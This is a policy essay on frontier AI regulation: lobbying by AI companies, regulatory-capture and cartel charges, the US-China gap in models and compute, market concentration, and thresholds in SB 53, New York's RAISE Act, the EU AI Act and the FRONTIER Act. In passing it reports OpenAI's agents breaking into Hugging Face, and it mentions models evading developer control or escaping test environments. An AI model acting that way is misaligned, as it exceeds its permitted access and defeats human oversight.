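Most of the experts worried that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One said developers had no reason to want such protection because they had not yet turned their models into successful products. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

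The argument about products is out of date. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. It now has a lead to protect. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to catch up while their own costs stay the same. These companies would then be deliberately seeking the advantage from existing practice described in the previous section.

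Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted press coverage into 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles. The articles all appeared around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international summits, when journalists were watching the companies closely. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common such behaviour is at other times, and a company that follows one of the patterns may still fail to change the rule.

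### What the companies have backed and opposed

OpenAI, the market leader, sought lighter rules in Europe, which counts against the idea that binding rules benefit the leading developers. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a forum post, recounts how the company lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries the strictest duties. TIME magazine revealed this lobbying in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Mistral, a much smaller French company, also sought lighter rules. Wei and colleagues report that its co-founder Cédric O, formerly a senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

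California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked the legislature to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred and to drop a planned state agency. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, but he vetoed it.

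A year later the same senator, Scott Wiener, proposed SB 53, which makes the biggest developers disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. According to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic said that the leading developers already had similar safety policies and that the bill would hold them to those policies while exempting start-ups. That fits the staffer's description of a company that wants its existing practice made law. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of California's own requirements. Industry associations opposed the bill, but Newsom signed it.

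In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company also privately lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, angering White House officials whose favour most technology executives were trying to win. Those officials complained that Anthropic had hired several people from the Biden administration. Such hiring is also a channel of influence by the standard that Wei and colleagues apply to others.

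Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to disagree over state laws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and preferred a requirement like one in Illinois. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI may have changed its position after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, or it may be trying to replace state laws with something milder, and only the text of a bill would show which.

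Most of the political spending, like most of the lobbying, opposes strict AI regulation. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes such regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a journalist's report quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Meta's spending to keep regulation away suggests that the company does not expect to profit from regulation.

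### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law. According to CNA, the draft would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and undergo independent evaluation. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

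The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the law would pre-empt, or override, state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

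This is much weaker than a licence. A developer could release a model without waiting for approval, and the government would have to prove its case in court to stop it.

Many safety advocates were angry, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected most to the combination of two clauses. One appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. The other required the federal government to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe before it could do so, and the judge would also weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

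Alex Bores, a New York legislator, compared the draft with the framework Anthropic published in June. In it, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores said the draft was weaker than that, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any state law.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. He also gave a reason for keeping it weaker, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse broad powers to write rules and shut models down. But he criticised the draft for not requiring evaluators to hold a government licence. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for customers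 by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that Anthropic would revise the pre-emption clause to make clearer that states keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models, but with protection against abuse, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage threshold came from California law and was probably due for review. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

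Cimino also said that the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. This appears to conflict with the reported ban on suspension by any other agency. Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June, so the company has an obvious interest in how a court would reconcile the two.

Self-interest is easiest to see in the suspension clause, but the clause would protect every developer from a hostile administration, including a start-up without allies in government, and would not give Anthropic an advantage over newcomers. If the draft is regulatory capture, it is the kind that most of the experts interviewed in 2024 feared, in which a company uses its expertise to write a rule it finds acceptable.

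### The cartel charge

Other critics say Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. When Anthropic published its framework the following June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse the company of wanting to lock in its dominance.

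The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the charge at greater length. It responds to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei urged companies and the government to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development so that safety can keep up. The article argues that heavy regulation would kill new companies, and that a slowdown would let the leading developers cut their enormous spending without fear that a competitor would overtake them. It adds that coordination with China would restrain the makers of cheap open-weight models. It compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the US government let industries form cartels.

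Part of the charge concerns the people who would check the companies. Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each developer with access like an employee's, and names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. According to The American Conservative, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but receives some from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

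A foundation grant gives a company much less control than a fee does, so if these accounts are right, the Accenture contract is the greater financial concern. The personal ties around METR raise a separate concern about fairness. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's rivals may reasonably doubt that an evaluator with friends at Anthropic will treat them equally.

Karpf argues that evaluators would have a conflict of interest even if they had no personal ties to laboratory staff. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Matching the engineers' pay would require money from people with a stake in the company. Amodei observes that bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch. Karpf replies that the government requires those firms to accept supervisors and can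 impose heavy fines.

A cartel could also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding had to be banned because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court could reject their safety argument too. Amodei has therefore asked for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

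Whether that would create a cartel depends on what the conversations cover. Developers that tell each other how a model escaped from a test environment can still compete just as hard. An agreement on release dates or on the size of the next training run would suspend competition and let the leader stay ahead. Congress has permitted supervised cooperation before, in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

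A law that slowed every developer would need no waiver, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than a private agreement. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method. Such regulation would remove the risk of a secret deal on prices or products, but it could still keep the companies in their current market positions, with Anthropic near the top.

### Testing the charge

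A rule that benefits a company can also benefit the public. A carmaker that already fits good brakes will gain from a law that requires them, and so will everyone on the road. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that this can happen in AI, using a game-theoretic model in which one company develops a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. In this model, well-designed rules can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. Badly designed minimum requirements can reduce safety, because the developer relies on the duties imposed on the adapter and makes less effort itself. The result is theoretical, but it bears on one request, described by an expert to Wei and colleagues, to regulate companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that develop them.

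The lobbying record also gives reason to doubt that binding rules benefit large developers as a group. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which argues against a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. But a rule can still give one large developer an advantage over the others. Anthropic already does much of the testing that it wants the law to require, so its rivals might have to spend more than it would to comply. Karpf makes this criticism of Amodei, though he thinks Amodei is sincere.

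Anthropic's June framework would also not kill new companies in their infancy, which is what The American Conservative fears regulation will do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. As with Altman's carve-out, a small start-up would be exempt but a serious challenger would not. The framework would cover such a challenger even if it had no revenue, because of its research spending.

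The R Street Institute applies the older theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI safety. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own sales. In this analogy, safety advocates are the Baptists. But in October 2026 they attacked Anthropic's bill as too weak, so the alliance the theory predicts was not holding.

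The critics also disagree about the motive. According to The American Conservative, the developers want a slowdown because they are losing money, while Karpf points out that Anthropic is profitable and winning. A commercial motive can be found for the same proposal whether a developer is losing money or making it, so finding one is poor evidence of bad faith. The accusers have interests of their own too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors that allege regulatory capture when a rule would cost them money.

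Better evidence would come from situations in which a sincere company and a self-serving one would act differently, such as private lobbying, where there is no public to impress. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's private lobbying against the moratorium in 2025 counts in its favour, since it strained relations with the White House. However, the private text of its draft bill was less demanding than the public framework, which counts against it.

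Another sign of a company's motives is how it responds to measures that would keep a rule's safety benefit but remove the competitive advantage the rule gives it, such as evaluators paid from public funds or subsidies to help challengers comply. Resistance would suggest that the company wants protection from competitors, since a developer that mainly wants safer AI has little reason to oppose such measures. It would also help to know whether the company still supports the rule after losing its lead, or when a rival's methods become the legal standard.

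Anthropic may soon provide more evidence. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that on 30 November Amodei published a letter proposing five kinds of safety regulation, some of which the company already follows voluntarily. Cimino has promised revised language for the bill. If the new draft again requires less than Amodei calls for in public, haste will be a less plausible explanation for the difference.

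## Who builds frontier models, and in which countries?

American firms build the best AI models, so premise 3 of the objection (the incumbents are mostly American) holds at the top of the market. Whether it holds further down depends on how good a model must be to count as a frontier model, and on whether we count models, computers or money. The figures also matter for premise 2, because if high costs have already limited the market to a few firms, a licence can do little to concentrate it further.

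### The best models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Those scores run only to the end of 2025, but newer ones look similar. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between the two. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests the gap could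 grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to American chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of American models. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones.

The gap looks far smaller in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the university's yearly AI survey, which puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 there, and the leading Chinese model was rated 1,464.

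A percentage of an Arena rating means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the American lead to 1.6% without changing any model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, which comes from chess, a 39-point lead means that the higher-rated model wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56% of the time. Voters with everyday questions therefore only slightly prefer the American model, though harder tests show a clear difference.

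Many customers care more about price than about a slight preference for one model. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee business. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91. Moonshot already competes with Anthropic for jobs like this. However, a regulator worried about cyberattacks would look at harder tests, and Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

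In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. Qian thinks they confuse the capability of the best models with other Chinese strengths that contribute little to it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The models come from a list that Epoch compiles by hand, using criteria such as technical advance, historical significance and citations. The count measures activity more than quality. OpenAI alone released 19 of the models, and most of South Korea's came from LG.

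### Where the frontier ends

The number of frontier developers, and of countries that have one, changes with the definition.

| What counts as a frontier model | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|
| The best public model in November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Any model better than the best Chinese one | OpenAI, Google and Meta as well |
| A model within about nine months of the best | Moonshot and Zhipu as well, and possibly Alibaba and DeepSeek |
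| A model within about a year of the best | More Chinese firms, and perhaps Mistral in France |
| Any notable model released in 2025 | LG in South Korea as well, and several universities |

It is unclear whether Mistral counts as a frontier developer. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, slightly below OpenAI's o1-mini, which had come out almost eight months earlier. Medium 3 was then about as far behind the frontier as some of the Chinese models, so a definition that included all of those models would probably have included Mistral too.

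*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. The comparison uses a different standard for each country, since hardly any of the Chinese firms would meet the one that limits the American count to three.

A definition based on training compute makes the frontier more American than one based on test scores. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2 Thinking, about a sixteenth as much. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145, against 150 for GPT-5. A law with a threshold between the two amounts of compute would have covered OpenAI and missed Moonshot, although their models were only a few months apart in ability.

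### Computers, chips and money

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 large systems, found a similar split, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI says they now play only marginal roles.

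Figures for Europe as a whole are harder to find. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will own about 5% of global capacity in 2031, China 15%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. It notes that very large sites already planned outside Europe, China and the United States total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 it projects for all of Europe. The Gulf states are part of this expansion, as places to build and as investors. Epoch warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

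Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by then. The world total was about 20 million, so counting the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also treat the known Chinese capacity as a lower bound.

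Estimates of the American advantage vary widely, but none is close to equality. Epoch's figures on where capacity is located imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one.

China is unlikely to close the gap in computing power with its own chips soon. Because US export controls limit the technology Huawei can use, Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

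The American lead in chips depends on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's Samsung is the only other company that makes comparable chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. These countries have bargaining power that a ranking of AI models would not show.

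The largest gap is in private investment. According to The Next Web (2026), American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, more than three-quarters of it in California, while Chinese companies attracted $12.4 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the Chinese government also finances AI through public funds. The ratio is narrower for spending on data centres and equipment. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five large American companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance $102 billion.

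### Developers with ties to several countries

A developer may have its headquarters in one country, its owner in another and its computers in a third, and the laws of all three may apply to it. The most important case is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but was bought by Google in 2014 and merged with Google's own AI laboratory in 2023. Epoch's index lists its Gemini models as both American and British. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher than any OpenAI model at the end of 2025, so the finding that every leading model is American depends on counting Gemini as American. Stanford credits Google with 12 notable models in 2025 and the United Kingdom with one.

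If DeepMind counted as British, the United Kingdom would have one of the world's best developers but would still have limited power over it. Parliament can bind DeepMind's London offices and staff, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, controls the budget, probably owns most of the computers, and could move the most sensitive work to California. Who owns a developer therefore matters more than where it is headquartered in determining which state gains power from a licence.

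Developers that rent their computers are harder to assign to a country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the company that owns them. If a French developer trained a model on computers rented from Microsoft in Sweden, the ownership figures would count the chips as American and the location figures would count them as Swedish, although the model was French. Swedish law would apply to the building, and American law would apply to Microsoft wherever the building was. Large American companies often build data centres abroad, so the 72% of capacity inside the United States understates the share that American firms control.

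Chinese developers have rented computers in other Asian countries, and the US government has been able to limit that too. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on lending computing power to Chinese firms, and that Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips to use. US law applied to the chips, so it affected both Zhipu, which is headquartered in China, and the data centres, which were neither Chinese nor American.

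American developers often rent their chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a competitor, as does SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and rents its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

### Why so few firms compete without a licence

Training costs explain much of the concentration. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, pointed out that a developer pays for computing power, data and staff before it sells anything, while each further use of the finished model costs little. Suppose training costs $2 billion and each unit of service costs $1 to provide. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit, while one that sells 100 million has an average cost of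 $21, so the larger firm can charge a price that the smaller one can't match without a loss. With costs like these, one producer can serve the whole market more cheaply than several, which economists call a natural monopoly.

Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency toward natural monopoly at the frontier and listed other forces that strengthen it. Adapting one model to many uses, from planning holidays to checking code, is cheaper than having separate firms build a model for each. Large technology companies already hold valuable data. Experienced engineers are scarce, and a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave a market leader. Behind the frontier, though, they expected intense competition, because those models need less computing power and more engineers know how to build them. One of their examples was Falcon, a freely available model from Abu Dhabi.

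The two economists later developed the argument for the journal Economic Policy. *AI monopolies*, the journal's summary, reports that Google DeepMind spent an estimated $650 million to train its Gemini model and that the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. At that rate, training a similarly ranked model a year later would cost $2.6 billion. Latecomers also find less free data, since 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's software from collecting their pages.

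The prediction about competition behind the frontier has come true, most clearly in China, where many developers offer similar models at low prices. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But no monopoly has formed at the frontier. OpenAI clearly led in mid-2023, but by late 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it, and Google and Meta were still competing.

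One reason may be that the most capable models are expensive to run as well as to train. If *v* in the example were $20 instead of $1, the two developers would have average costs of $22 and $40. The smaller developer's average cost would then be less than twice the larger one's, instead of seven times as high. Fable 5's bill of nearly $49 for one website suggests that running it is expensive, although the price also has to cover training and profit. Google and Meta could also pay for AI research with advertising revenue, so they did not have to sell many AI services first.

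Other challengers need customers or investors to pay for the next model, and the leaders have far more of both. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power for the next model.

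Some AI capacity is still left for newcomers. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. But this may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's capacity and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026.

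AI developers depend more on their suppliers when there are few of them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the main type of AI chip, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. A cloud company that also sells its own AI models could charge competing developers more or serve them last. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that free models would not solve this problem because running them requires the same chips and cloud services.

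Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that prevent such behaviour in advance, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one complaint at a time. Their proposals include making cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms, separating cloud businesses from the businesses that depend on them, and providing public computing power. They expect this kind of regulation to increase innovation by giving smaller firms fair access to what they need. A safety licence would not do that, since it adds a requirement for developers without providing any resources. But Narechania and Sitaraman's account of the industry weakens the objection in one respect, because it describes an oligopoly that formed without any licence.

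### What a licence could add

Because entry already costs billions of dollars, licensing would mainly affect developers that have the money but are refused a licence or delayed. Very few newcomers have that much money, but xAI did. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by March 2025 it had the world's most powerful AI supercomputer, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion. That July, its Grok 4 model scored 147 on Epoch's index, about the same as OpenAI's o3. A regulator that judged developers by their record would have had little evidence about xAI.

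If a regulator had made xAI wait a year before training, a competitor could by then have bought the same computing power for about $5.4 billion, $1.6 billion less than xAI had paid, because AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. xAI could have earned back some of that difference by renting out the machine, but its most likely customers would have been the developers it wanted to overtake.

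Losing even one such challenger would matter in a market with so few firms. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Five equal firms give a total of 2,000, and four give 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the total by more than 100, to above 1,800. By that standard, a licence requirement that kept out one of five equal competitors would do serious harm, although real shares are unequal and a newcomer's is usually small at first.

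Licensing could have a larger effect among the firms a few months behind the frontier. There are more of them, they have less money, and their low prices limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for ordinary work. A three-month review would lengthen a gap of six and a half months by almost half, and could make their models outdated before customers could buy them. Most of these firms are Chinese. A licence can't make the top of the ranking any more American, but if it covered these cheaper competitors, it could increase the American share of the rest of the US market.

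## Which developers would the rules cover?

The usual reply to the centralisation objection is that the rules need not cover small firms. Republican congressman Scott Franklin makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier models, in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. He says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not on start-ups.

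The reply is clearly right about the smallest firms. A company that rents someone else's model to build a tax-advice service would fall far below the thresholds that legislators have considered. It is less clear whether the reply should reassure a firm that hopes to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. That firm will cross the threshold if it succeeds, and it needs to know whether the rules that then apply will merely cost it money or make it wait.

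### Laws already passed

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier models. None of these laws creates a licensing system, because developers can train and release models without official approval.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
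| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same thresholds | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| The EU's AI Act | Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it does not approve models in advance |

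Illinois's SB 315 is a transparency law like those of the other two states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups the three as closely related statutes.

New York came closest to a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban and followed California instead. Even under the ban, developers would not have needed a licence, since each would have judged the risk for itself and faced any penalties afterwards.

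The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, and the AI Act has no revenue test, so a small developer with a large model has the same basic duties as Google. But a model above the threshold is only presumed to be dangerous enough for these duties to apply. Its developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. If a model turns out to pose a serious risk, the Commission can have it restricted or withdrawn.

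A law can cover a developer but not some of what it does. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and suggests that unclear limits on the duty to report may be part of the reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with European and other rules, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope can hold up legislation.

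### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest tier covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over one.

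A developer enters the second tier if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year and register with the department. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. These developers must also hire an outside verifier, which gets access to their staff and unredacted records and reports to the government at least every six months.

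A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, whatever its models could do. Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, would cover a developer based on its research spending alone. The bill puts less of a burden on well-funded newcomers, but it leaves their models without an audit until the companies start to earn money.

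The bill would give newcomers less time to comply. Developers in the second tier when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish a framework, complete an audit and register, while one that qualified two years later would have 90 days. Today's largest developers would also have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the department first licensed one with room for a client. A later arrival would have 90 days, even if every verifier was fully booked. Congress could remove this disadvantage by giving every developer a year.

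A second-tier developer must register and pay a fee before it may develop, release or operate a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the registration clause gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete filing. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which would add about 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion over three years, or more than $900,000 a day. The bill does create a real licence for verifiers, issued by the department. The department would revoke the licence of a verifier that passed models with inadequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it.

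The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer was in the lowest tier. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A 90-day suspension could ruin a firm with only one model to sell, but a newcomer would not face one merely for lacking a track record, because the Secretary would have to find an imminent danger.

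Compliance costs are uncertain, and the figures in the debate can mislead. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is not an estimate of compliance costs, since about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. It also covers state AI laws in general, only a few of which deal with frontier models.

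The thresholds limit the burden as a share of a developer's AI spending. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year, the figure used earlier for a licence. A developer at the bottom of the second tier would pay $30 million over three years, or 3% of the $1 billion it spent on AI development. If compliance in the top tier cost five times as much, the smallest developer there would pay 1.5% of its AI spending. Costs like these will seldom decide who competes, so premise 2 is a weak objection to this bill.

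### Proposals that come closer to a licence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body should review frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and start-ups would be exempt. A voluntary review is not a licence, but it would become approval regulation with a short deadline if it were compulsory and the body could refuse a model. A challenger spending $200 million a month would then lose $200 million during a 30-day review, compared with $600 million during a three-month one.

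*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the think tank Third Way, goes further and proposes mandatory vetting to determine whether each frontier model is safe to release. Every covered developer would have to wait for this vetting before releasing a model.

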